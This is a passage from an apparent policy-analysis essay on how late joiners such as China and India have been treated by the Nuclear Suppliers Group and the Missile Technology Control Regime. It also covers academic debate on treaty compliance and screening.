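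The group took no action, and any collective response would have needed China's consent. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) reports on a workshop in Brussels with officials from 30 member governments. Some participants thought China might seek a formal exception for Pakistan, as the United States had done for India. Others said that so little trade was at stake that it wasn't worth negotiating criteria for an exception. Participants warned that the group would lose credibility if it reached no understanding with China, but few saw much benefit in making it a more formal organisation.

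The chance of expulsion, q in the model set out earlier, was close to zero. China also had a good deal to gain by supporting an ally and giving its reactor industry a first foreign customer.

### Was this defection?

The answer depends on whether the exemption covered the later reactors. China's best argument is that the exemption applies to agreements as well as contracts, and a broad agreement on nuclear cooperation can come years before the contract for a particular reactor. Neither China's 2004 statement nor the agreement it relies on is public, and the list above comes from an American account given four years later.

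But if a general promise of cooperation is enough, the exemption never ends, and a late joiner can go on supplying an old customer as if it had never joined. Disclosing existing deals on entry was presumably meant to prevent this. If the American list is accurate, the third and fourth reactors at Chashma were already outside what China had declared. The Karachi reactors are even harder to defend, because they have a different design, are at another site and were begun 11 years after China joined. China's conduct is most fairly described as using an ambiguous exemption at first and then stretching it until little was left of the rule. By the time of the Karachi sales, China was in effect defecting, although it never admitted to breaking a rule and the group never found that it had.

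The founders could easily have reduced the ambiguity by requiring China to submit a closed list of projects, publishing that list, and setting a date after which no new work would count as an existing project. These steps would not have stopped China if it was determined to sell, but it would have had to break the rule openly.

### The bargain of 2008

India had attacked the NPT for decades as "nuclear apartheid", a phrase Jaswant Singh put in the title of a 1998 essay, a few months after India tested again and shortly before he became foreign minister. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons because they had tested early enough. In India's view, the suppliers' group made this worse, because a club of exporters now made the rules instead of a treaty that at least let most countries vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) also describes a shift from the treaty to an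 association of nuclear "haves".

In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, promised to open nuclear trade with it. France and Russia supported this because they hoped to sell reactors. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including China, adopted by consensus the waiver that allowed the trade (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008).

*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had promised or done. India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, with an Additional Protocol. It would follow the group's guidelines, keep effective export controls, and not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end production of material for weapons. In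 return, members could sell India reactors, fuel and related goods for use in its safeguarded civil plants.

India kept its weapons and military plants, and decided which plants were civil. Outlook India's *The New US Proposal* printed an earlier American draft. That draft based the waiver on India's commitments. The final version adds that India had reiterated those commitments on 5 September, the day before the vote. India's foreign minister had issued a statement that day to reassure the doubters.

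The waiver does not specify what would happen if India tested another weapon. Any member may call for consultations, and the group's guidelines would then allow members to agree to stop supplies. American law is stricter. It requires the United States to cut off exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that tests, unless the president waives the requirement (Carnegie Endowment, 2008). A test could therefore force American companies to stop supplying India while their foreign competitors continued.

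In his *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, published by Outlook India, India's prime minister welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". India soon signed supply agreements with many countries. The United States had done the most to win the waiver, but American companies had not yet started nuclear trade with India when the Congressional Research Service wrote *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India's 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents was discouraging them.

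### Did the waiver damage the regime?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics had three main reasons. Countries such as Argentina and South Africa had given up the option of nuclear weapons before they could trade freely, but India had received much the same access while keeping its weapons. Imported fuel for civil reactors would also free India's scarce domestic uranium for military use. And an exemption for one country would encourage other countries to ask for their own.

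The counterargument is that excluding India had achieved very little. India had built its weapons anyway, and according to IDSA, only 6 of its 23 reactors in operation or under construction were open to foreign inspection under safeguards before the deal. India agreed to place eight more under safeguards, which raised the safeguarded share of its thermal capacity from about 34 per cent to about 60 per cent. It also promised to apply the group's export rules, which it had previously been free to ignore.

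These gains are real but smaller than the list of commitments makes them look. India had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998 and had no history of selling enrichment technology, so some of its promises were to keep doing what it already did. Inspecting more civil reactors also does little to limit a country's arsenal when its military plants stay closed to inspectors. The safeguards did reduce the number of places where India could make plutonium for weapons without breaking a promise.

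The damage is harder to measure. No country left the NPT in the following decade to demand similar treatment. The strongest evidence for the critics is China's trade with Pakistan. Pakistan announced the two new Chashma reactors a month after the waiver, and governments that had just made an exception for India had little standing to object. But China had been supplying Pakistan since long before 2008, and had signed for the second Chashma reactor before anyone proposed an exception for India. The waiver probably made the later sales harder to oppose, but it is much less clear that the waiver caused them. Hibbs reports that participants at the Brussels workshop three years later could not agree whether India was a "singular exception" or the start of a new policy of bringing in every supplier.

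### India's application and the next veto

The United States announced in 2010 that it would support India's entry into the suppliers' group and three other export-control bodies. Other members had national and sometimes geostrategic reasons for wanting India in, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan about a week later. In June, India joined the missile exporters' regime, where China has no vote. The suppliers' group met in Seoul that month but reached no decision on India.

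China said that members must belong to the NPT. It proposed that the group agree on criteria for all applicants outside the treaty before considering particular countries, which would mean treating Pakistan's application the same way as India's. Several other members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, also had doubts about admitting India without agreed criteria.

China's position has some merit. India would be the first member to enter with neither full-scope safeguards nor the status of a recognised nuclear-weapon state. The founders admitted France although it had not joined the NPT, but that was before the group made full-scope safeguards its central rule. Still, a government that considered the treaty essential would be unlikely to have spent the previous years building reactors in Pakistan. China's rivalry with India and its friendship with Pakistan explain its conduct better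 than concern for the treaty does.

China accepted the waiver in 2008 because the other doubters had given way by the end of the talks, and it would have had to defy the United States alone. In 2016, other members joined China in opposing India's membership. The stakes were also higher, because the waiver only let India buy nuclear goods, while membership would have given it a permanent vote, including on Pakistan's application.

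IDSA argues that the group should judge India and Pakistan on their records. India could offer unsafeguarded civil reactors for inspection, whereas Pakistan had none left to offer, was expanding its production of plutonium for weapons, and had been home to the Khan network. On those grounds, India has a much stronger case. But the group cannot settle the matter by comparing records, because a member that favours Pakistan must also agree.

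In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had recently chaired the group, circulated a draft with nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. They included separating civil from military plants, bringing an Additional Protocol into force, and not testing nuclear weapons. India had already done or promised most of this. Under the draft, a state admitted this way would also promise not to veto another applicant from outside the treaty. Pakistan complained that the terms suited India, and critics thought them too weak.

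Even if India had given that undertaking, Pakistan would have had little reason to rely on it. Once inside, India could have objected on other grounds, such as Pakistan's export record, and nobody could have overruled it. Admitting both countries on the same day would avoid the problem, but some members that would accept India do not want Pakistan. Deciding admissions by majority vote would also avoid it, but the members would have to adopt that rule by consensus. In 2026 neither India nor Pakistan was a member.

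### What India still has to gain

The waiver had already given India most of what it needed from the group. In the model's terms, it raised O, the value of staying outside. With the original numbers, the largest one-time concession a state would make to join is (10 − 4 − 3)/0.1 = 30. If a waiver raises O from 3 to 5, that falls to (10 − 4 − 5)/0.1 = 10. The numbers are only illustrative, but they fit India's behaviour. India kept its promise of an Additional Protocol, which took effect in 2014, but it has refused the larger concession that China demands, joining the NPT, because that would mean disarming.

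Membership still has some value for India beyond status. The waiver left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology subject to the group's ordinary rules, and in 2011 the members changed those rules so that only parties to the NPT could qualify. India protested but had no vote. Argentina and Brazil had obtained an accommodation in the same text.

The founders gave up leverage by granting the waiver before discussing membership. They could have offered access in stages, with more trade as India placed more plants under safeguards or accepted a binding ban on tests. They would now find it hard to threaten to withdraw the waiver, because restoring the old rule for India would take a consensus that includes India's suppliers. Individual governments can still stop selling, however, and India, which had almost no foreign fuel or reactor contracts before 2008, now has some that it could lose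 if it tested again.

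## How did missile exporters outside the Missile Technology Control Regime come to follow its rules?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) admitted India in 2016 but has never admitted China, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group has admitted China but not India. Before applying to the MTCR in 2004, China had promised three times to follow its rules, each time in return for relief from American penalties. China's record shows how much founders can get from a state they keep outside.

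### What the seven founders agreed

Five governments began talks in 1983, and Canada and Japan joined them later. According to NTI, the seven reached an interim agreement in 1985 and announced the MTCR on 16 April 1987. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, so they set the limits at a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. A simple early warhead weighs about 500 kilograms, and a missile with a range of 300 kilometres can reach an enemy's cities in a compact region such as the Middle East.

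Category I covers systems that meet both limits, along with their main parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Category II covers lesser components, goods that also have civilian uses, and complete missiles or drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load. Members are to refuse nearly all Category I exports but can approve Category II exports case by case. In 1993 they extended the presumption of refusal to missiles of any size that they believe a buyer intends to use to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

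A missile can fly farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller and a critic can disagree in good faith about whether one that carries 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres exceeds the MTCR's numerical limits. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI model could cause a similar dispute, because a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it computes for longer on each question. The MTCR's limits also cover rockets that launch satellites, since much the same rocket can carry a warhead. They exclude manned aircraft, which can carry a nuclear bomb much farther and which several of the founders export.

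Each member applies the guidelines through its own export law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists six factors that a government should weigh when reviewing an export, including the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will acquire the goods. Members must also require a licence for unlisted goods if they have warned the exporter that a buyer may want them for a missile covered by the guidelines. The guidelines set no penalty for an outsider that sells what members refuse to sell, but the United States created one in its own law.

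### How American law put a price on staying outside

In November 1990 Congress told the president to punish foreign companies that knowingly helped countries outside the regime obtain controlled missile technology. A company that sold Category II goods would lose missile-related American export licences and government contracts for two years. One that sold Category I goods would lose all American government contracts, and all licences for arms and other controlled goods, for at least two years. In serious cases the United States would also ban imports of the company's products. The president could waive these penalties.

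US law exempted sales from penalties if an MTCR member had approved them. An Italian company that sold guidance parts with a valid licence from Rome faced no penalty, but a Chinese company that sold the same parts with Beijing's approval did. A non-member could get the same protection if it controlled its exports under an understanding with the United States and Washington accepted its adherence as genuine. This gave non-members a reason to follow the regime's rules without joining.

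The Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* argues that following the rules also had commercial benefits, because exporters who controlled their most dangerous sales found it easier to expand their other technology sales, and buyers who accepted the rules could import more advanced goods.

In the model set out earlier, the American law lowered O, the value of staying outside, but only for a state that wanted American goods or customers. China wanted both. It had begun selling satellite launches to foreign companies, and most of the satellites were American or contained American parts, so they needed an American export licence before they could be launched in China. The law was also harsher on state-run economies, so sanctions for one Chinese company's sale could extend to all the government's work on missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft.

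### China's three promises

China did not help write the MTCR's rules and sold missiles freely in the 1980s. In 1988 it emerged that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. China was also developing the M-11, a smaller missile that Pakistan wanted. It put the M-11's range at just under 300 kilometres, which would keep the missile outside Category I. American officials answered that with a slightly lighter load the M-11 would exceed both the range and payload limits.

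In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese M-11 missile technology for Pakistan. China promised in February 1992 to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, the promise covered only the original 1987 guidelines, which members revised less than a year after China made it.

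That September, President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Beijing considered this a breach of an American promise to reduce such sales. In August 1993 the United States found that China had again sent M-11 technology to Pakistan, and imposed new sanctions. According to the Indian news agency PTI, China's vice foreign minister called the sanctions a "naked hegemonic act" and said that China's 1992 promise had depended on the United States lifting its earlier sanctions, and that China would now have to reconsider it.

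Both American findings concerned only Category II components, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. There were also reports that China had delivered whole missiles, and in 1999 American intelligence stated publicly that Pakistan had M-11s from China. A formal finding in 1993 that China had sold whole missiles would have required the much harsher Category I penalties, which would also have hurt American satellite makers, but the Clinton administration said it lacked sufficient proof. The chance of full punishment was therefore lower than the chance of detection, as in the earlier model when members catch a cheat but will not expel it.

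On 4 October 1994 the United States and China made a second bargain, which Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, described as history repeating itself. The United States agreed to lift the 1993 sanctions, and China agreed not to export surface-to-surface missiles that the MTCR controlled. This time China also settled the argument over the M-11 in the Americans' favour by accepting "inherent capability", the principle that a missile counts as over the limit if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres in any configuration, whatever range its maker advertises.

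In 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support China's entry into the MTCR. A leaked White House memo listed what China would gain, including prestige, influence over the regime's decisions and substantial protection from American missile sanctions. China replied that it was studying the matter.

China made its third promise on 21 November 2000. In a statement printed by Outlook India, its foreign ministry said China had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Scoblic's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (2000) reports that, in exchange, the United States resumed processing licences for satellite launches on Chinese rockets and waived sanctions for China's earlier transfers to Pakistan and Iran. The United States still imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers.

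Less than a year later, in September 2001, the United States imposed sanctions again because a Chinese company had sent missile technology to Pakistan. The United States also stopped issuing the satellite licences.

China wrote most of the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules into its own law without joining the regime. It published export regulations for missile technology in August 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls* found their list of controlled items virtually identical to the regime's. The regulations also barred exports of unlisted goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use them directly in a programme for weapons of mass destruction.

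China applied for membership in July 2004. Members could not reach consensus on its application when they met in Seoul that October, and ten other applicants, including Romania, Kazakhstan and Slovenia, also failed to get in, according to the Arms Control Association. At the next annual meeting, in Madrid, members did not take up China's application. They have never formally rejected it, and they don't need to, because admission requires consensus.

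### Why China changed, and how far

The political scientist Evan Medeiros has studied these negotiations most closely. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Medeiros's 2007 book, *Reluctant Restraint*, American diplomacy played a significant and lasting role in changing China's behaviour. Medeiros's 2002 thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, explains that three things inside China helped or hindered this influence: how far its leaders accepted the case against spreading weapons, whether its bureaucracy could carry out its promises, and what else its leaders wanted from foreign policy.

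The timing suggests that sanctions produced the first two promises, since both came within 14 months of new penalties and helped get them lifted. But the United States sanctioned China twice over the same missile and the same customer, so the first promise had changed little. Lifting sanctions in exchange for promises can also give a state an incentive to misbehave. In 1994 and 2000, the United States made concessions to get China to stop doing what, in the American view, it had already agreed to stop.

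Satellite launches gave China a commercial reason to cooperate, and the prospect of more launches helped to secure its promise in 2000. The regulations of 2002 fit more closely with China's wish for a better image and better relations with Washington than with its interest in launches, since China issued them while the licences were blocked. The regulations came two months before President Jiang Zemin visited President George W. Bush in Texas. China then published a policy paper on export controls in December 2003 and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

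Unlike in the 1980s, China by then also had specialists who could draft such rules, but enforcing them was harder. According to the Arms Control Association, customs officers at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment to scan vehicles and large containers. The government published no figures on licences refused or violations prosecuted, and it relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales. Officials also took a narrow view of which civilian goods could have military uses, especially when the buyer was in Iran.

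Medeiros finds that American pressure worked better on nuclear exports than on missile exports. China came to accept the case against spreading nuclear weapons, but it saw its missile promises as political favours tied to its overall relations with the United States. When the United States did something that China considered a threat to its security, such as building missile defences, China became less willing to keep those promises. A state can follow rules to avoid the harm of being excluded without believing it is obliged to follow them, and its restraint may then last only as long as exclusion would harm it.

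China's behaviour still changed substantially. In the late 1980s its companies sold complete missiles to customers across the Middle East, South Asia and North Africa. By the early 2000s, Medeiros reports, they were mainly selling a few countries components and know-how that also had civilian uses, but these sales still substantially helped missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. Testimony published by Iran Watch describes more recent transfers as partly limited by the regime's standards but still harmful. The trade has continued, and in September 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on a Beijing research institute and several Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's long-range missile programme. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the Chinese government approved a sale, overlooked it or failed to notice it.

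China's main complaint was that it had to follow rules it could not shape. The MTCR addresses its guidelines to members and "those adhering unilaterally", but only members can change them. In 2004, China called the American sanctions "wrong practices". It also objected that the founders restricted missiles, which China could sell competitively, while remaining free to sell advanced fighters to customers such as Taiwan. This objection has some merit, because a fighter can also deliver a nuclear weapon. The complaint about having no vote is weaker for 1998 to 2004 than for later years, because China had not yet taken up the American offer to support its entry.

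In *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* (2004), Zaborsky argued for admitting China. Membership would have given China more reason to defend the rules as its own. But members share information about suspicious buyers and refused sales, and this information could reach those buyers if a new member's companies were still dealing with them. American and British officials told the Arms Control Association that members set China's application aside because of its record on keeping promises. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but all three agreed that China had much more to do.

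### What other states gave up to join

Russia had more to bargain with than China did. In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, along with the technology to make them. The United States called this a Category I transfer and in May 1992 imposed two years of sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian Space Research Organisation. India and Russia replied that the engines were for launching satellites. Such engines are poorly suited to missiles because they take a long time to fuel, but the MTCR's rules also cover space rockets.

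In 1993 Russia agreed to sell India only finished engines, not the technology to make them, and to follow the MTCR's guidelines. In return it gained access to the market for commercial satellite launches and a paid role in the space station programme. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995 and kept its entire missile arsenal. India received seven engines. The dispute delayed its acquisition of the technology by years, but it developed its own engine, which first flew successfully in 2014.

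South Africa had much less leverage. In 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa's state arms company for obtaining missile technology from Israel. It waived the penalties on Israel, which promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines. South Africa wanted to turn its missile programme into a civilian satellite launcher, but the United States objected, and the launcher's commercial prospects were doubtful. South Africa dismantled the programme and joined the MTCR in 1995.

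Brazil joined the same year after dropping its plans for long-range military missiles, but it kept its satellite launcher. All three of the launcher's attempts to reach orbit failed, the last in 2003, when it exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. Brazil and South Africa were both middle-sized powers leaving military or minority rule behind, but they got different terms on the same technology. This may be largely because South Africa's launcher had grown out of a missile meant for nuclear weapons, while Brazil's came from a civilian space programme.

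From 1993 American policy was that new members should give up missiles above the MTCR's limits unless the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised them as nuclear-weapon states. Ukraine resisted. It had inherited one of the Soviet Union's largest missile factories and had already given up the nuclear weapons on its soil. In 1998 the United States supported Ukraine's entry even though it kept its Scud missiles and the right to build missiles with ranges up to 500 kilometres. Ukraine also agreed, under American pressure, not to supply turbines for a nuclear power plant in Iran.

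South Korea was under a separate limit, having promised the United States in 1979 not to build missiles with ranges above 180 kilometres. When South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, the United States let it build missiles with ranges up to 300 kilometres, after North Korea had tested a much longer-range missile over Japan. The two countries raised the limit again in 2012 and abolished it in 2021. The MTCR allowed this because it restricts members' exports, not the missiles they build for themselves. South Korea also wanted a satellite launcher and bought help from Russia because the United States would not share the technology, as two former American officials recall in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*.

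India did best of all, becoming a member in 2016 without giving up any missile, even though it had tested one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It had been a target of the 1992 sanctions and had promised to follow the guidelines in the year of its nuclear waiver. Membership also helped it get better weapons. India and Russia had kept the range of BrahMos, their joint cruise missile, just below 300 kilometres, and within a year of India's entry they tested a version that flew farther.

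| State | Year of entry | Main concession | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1995 | Missile and satellite-launcher programmes | An end to missile sanctions |
| Brazil | 1995 | Plans for long-range military missiles | Satellite launcher |
| Russia | 1995 | Sale of engine technology to India | Missile arsenal, launch market and space station work |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Turbine sale to Iran | Scuds and missiles of up to 500 km |
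| South Korea | 2001 | Missiles above 300 km, until 2012 | Longer range than under its 1979 promise |
| India | 2016 | Export controls in line with the guidelines | All its missiles |

States with large arsenals, important industries or strategic value to Washington got better terms. Terms also depended on timing. South Africa negotiated when the United States faced no serious rival, while India joined when the United States wanted a partner against China. The harshest terms were mostly one-time demands to destroy or abandon something, which, under the earlier model, should do less harm to later compliance than lasting burdens. South Africa has not revived its missile programme, though it has also had little reason to.

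### Did the regime slow the spread of missiles?

Supporters of the MTCR point first to the Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq jointly tried to build with help from European companies before abandoning the project. Supporters also cite Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya, and the Central European countries that destroyed old Soviet missiles partly in order to join. The Arms Control Association regards the technology embargo as only a contributing factor, even in the strongest cases. In Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa, domestic politics and a safer region mattered at least as much, and generous American aid influenced Egypt.

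Several regional powers failed to advance their missile programmes during the regime's first decade, according to the bookseller Akademika's summary of Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003). North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel then tested medium-range missiles. In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry concludes that the regime can weaken a state's determination for a while but cannot stop it from eventually building missiles.

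Later assessments disagree, partly because they measure different things. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* looks at the whole world and finds that the spread of such missiles has been suppressed to a remarkable degree. Clingendael's *The MCTR at 30* (2017) looks at the countries of most concern and finds that Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria all made progress. According to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, a report for the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff found that the regime's effectiveness against complete missiles "had eroded". These findings could all be right if export controls mostly stop governments that are only moderately interested in missiles.

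Suppliers outside the regime made the spread of missiles much worse. North Korea sold missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan, Syria, Libya and others. American sanctions had little effect because North Korea had almost no trade with the United States to lose. In talks in 2000, North Korea asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, and the Americans refused. In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, but the United States soon let the ship continue because no international law forbade the sale.

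Iran bought missiles from North Korea and later became an exporter itself. Both countries have supplied weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia is an MTCR member, but the guidelines restrict only what members sell, so it could buy from both countries without violating them. Penalizing outsiders thus did most to restrain states that wanted to trade with the founders, and the remaining missile sellers no longer had to compete with those states.

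### The United States loosens its own reading

The MTCR's founders did not expect drones to become ordinary weapons. Large drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fall into Category I, so American governments refused many customers, some of whom bought Chinese drones instead. From 2017 the United States asked other members to relax the rules for slower drones, but they did not agree, even after it changed its proposal several times to meet their objections. In July 2020 the first Trump administration unilaterally began treating selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II.

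In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden went further with a memorandum that allowed more missile exports to close partners and permitted help for other members' military missiles, according to Flatoff (2025), in *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*. It also permitted help for satellite launchers in some countries outside the regime. On 15 September 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it does exports of manned fighters. The change cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, Reuters reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025). An American official told Reuters that the aim was to stop "ceding that space" to Turkey, which is an MTCR member, and to China.

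The changes in 2026 have been smaller. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes it easier to sell allies some civilian cargo and crop-spraying drones that fall below the Category I limits. Officials expected it to reduce licence applications by about 30 a year. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, says that further reforms to how the United States applies the regime "may be appropriate". A space policy issued the same month gives the State and Commerce departments until 18 December to update export controls on launch technology.

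Defenders of these changes note that the guidelines always allowed rare exceptions, and that the United States had been stricter than they required. In CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, Sean Wilson, a former White House official, writes that Washington had turned a presumption of refusal into a policy of refusal, even towards close allies. Slow drones are also poor at delivering nuclear weapons because air defences can easily shoot them down. These are good reasons to change the rule, but the guidelines still put large drones in Category I, and the 2025 policy is hard to reconcile with a strong presumption against exporting them.

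Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warns that it will be harder to stop other governments from claiming the same discretion and selling missile technology to their friends. There is little evidence so far that any have followed the American example. China was already selling large drones before 2020, and North Korea and Iran needed no precedent. There is clearer evidence of unequal treatment. The United States sanctioned China for reading the limits in a way that allowed it to sell the M-11, but no other member had a comparable penalty to impose when the United States reinterpreted them to sell the Reaper. American sanctions law also exempts sales that a member has approved.

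The change has not hurt most of the states that accepted the rules later. The United States has approved exports of drones to India and of Tomahawk cruise missiles to Australia and the Netherlands, according to the United States Studies Centre's *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence*. South Africa has more reason to object, because it gave up a satellite launcher in the 1990s under American pressure, and the United States is now prepared to help launcher programmes in some countries that never joined.

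## Do harsh entry terms make late joiners break the rules?

South Africa destroyed its missile programme to join the Missile Technology Control Regime and has not revived it. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group on ordinary terms and kept selling reactors to Pakistan. These cases are only weak evidence that harsh terms don't lead to violations, because the two states differed in almost every other respect.

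It is hard to test whether harsh entry terms make late joiners break rules they would have kept under lighter terms, because we can't observe the same state joining under both, and comparisons between states are misleading. Founders tend to save their harshest terms for applicants they already distrust. WTO members wrote special rules for China because they doubted that it would run a market economy, so if China then fails to run one, that may only mean their doubts were correct. States that find the terms unbearable can stay out, as Vanuatu did for 11 years, and they have no record as members during that time. Members of any group may also comply only because the rules require little of them.

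### Is a good record good news?

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about what a good record of compliance means. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this with statistics, since one would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is reasonable because officials save effort by following an existing rule, long negotiations fit a treaty to its parties' interests, and governments feel some duty to obey the law.

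In their view, few breaches are deliberate. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, the government may lack money or trained staff, or the required changes may take years. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required members to report how much of these chemicals they used. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported fully. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.

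Chayes and Chayes also make a version of the claim that harsh terms lead to breaches. They argue that if breaches are widespread, the original bargain probably neglected the interests of the states bound by it. A late joiner is especially exposed to such neglect because it took no part in the negotiations that were supposed to fit the treaty to its parties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states may have good compliance records because they sign easy treaties. They imagine a school district that has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. A member of its school board notices roughly as few mistakes at the district's concerts as at those in a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

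Their example of a trade treaty shows why harder rules need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Either could gain for a while by cheating, until the other punished it by raising its own tariffs again. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. In their calculation, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

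The two sides draw different conclusions from the rules on oil discharges from tankers. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and almost every owner complied, although the equipment was expensive. Inspectors can see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which fits the view that compliance depends mainly on rules being clear and easy to check. But Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because violations became easier to detect and more heavily punished at the same time, the case can't show how much each change improved compliance.

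Both sides would expect compliance problems from a late joiner with heavy continuing duties. Chayes and Chayes would offer technical help, more time or a revised bargain. Downs and colleagues would instead strengthen penalties, and also raise the possibility of admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules.

### Does a treaty change its members or select them?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, provides an unusually good test. Governments that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty must let people pay foreigners freely for imports, services and interest. IMF members can put off accepting it for as long as they like, but acceptance is permanent. Scholars can therefore compare governments that have accepted it with those that have not.

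Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that promising the IMF not to restrict payments itself changes how a government behaves. The promise gives investors a clear standard for judging the government, brings regular reviews by IMF staff, and gives foreign companies and governments grounds for complaint. The IMF rarely punishes breaches, so the pressure comes mostly from investors and traders who can take their business elsewhere. Simmons estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable governments that had not signed.

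*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reaches a different conclusion from the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years observed and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But among governments that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

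Statisticians can adjust for visible differences between countries, such as growth or reserves of foreign currency, but not so easily for a finance minister's belief in open markets. The model that von Stein used deals with this by giving each decision an unobserved part:

tendency to sign = observed factors + μ

tendency to restrict payments = observed factors + ε

If the unmeasured influences on signing (μ) and on restricting payments (ε) are unrelated, the ordinary comparison measures the effect of signing. If they are negatively correlated, governments that are keen to sign also tend to be reluctant to restrict payments, and the comparison wrongly attributes that reluctance to the treaty. The estimated correlation for signatories was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to +1. After correcting for it, von Stein found that signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year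 after a government had lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. On this account, Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because meeting the entry requirements takes enough effort to keep out governments that would not comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. A government that plans to sign may remove its restrictions early to prepare, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing. They also found that the model cannot give reliable estimates, because it includes a variable marking the years after signing, which identifies signatories perfectly. When they switched off the correction for unobserved factors, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 to about 14 points. Most of the fall from Simmons's 27 points therefore came from other choices,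 such as how the model handles the passing of time.

They then took 66 countries that signed during a six-year window and searched 1,634 other six-year windows for similar countries that had not signed. They found close matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories. The matched countries had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in their openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade pact and level of democracy. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

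That interval is very wide, and matching accounts for a minister's convictions only indirectly, through measures such as openness to capital. The matched signatories are also unusual. In one version of the data, the share of them restricting payments fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent in the four years before signing, so the IMF had screened them much less than most signatories. This makes their later improvement more impressive, but part of it may come from the IMF's entry condition rather than the promise, because the IMF seldom let a government sign while it still had restrictions.

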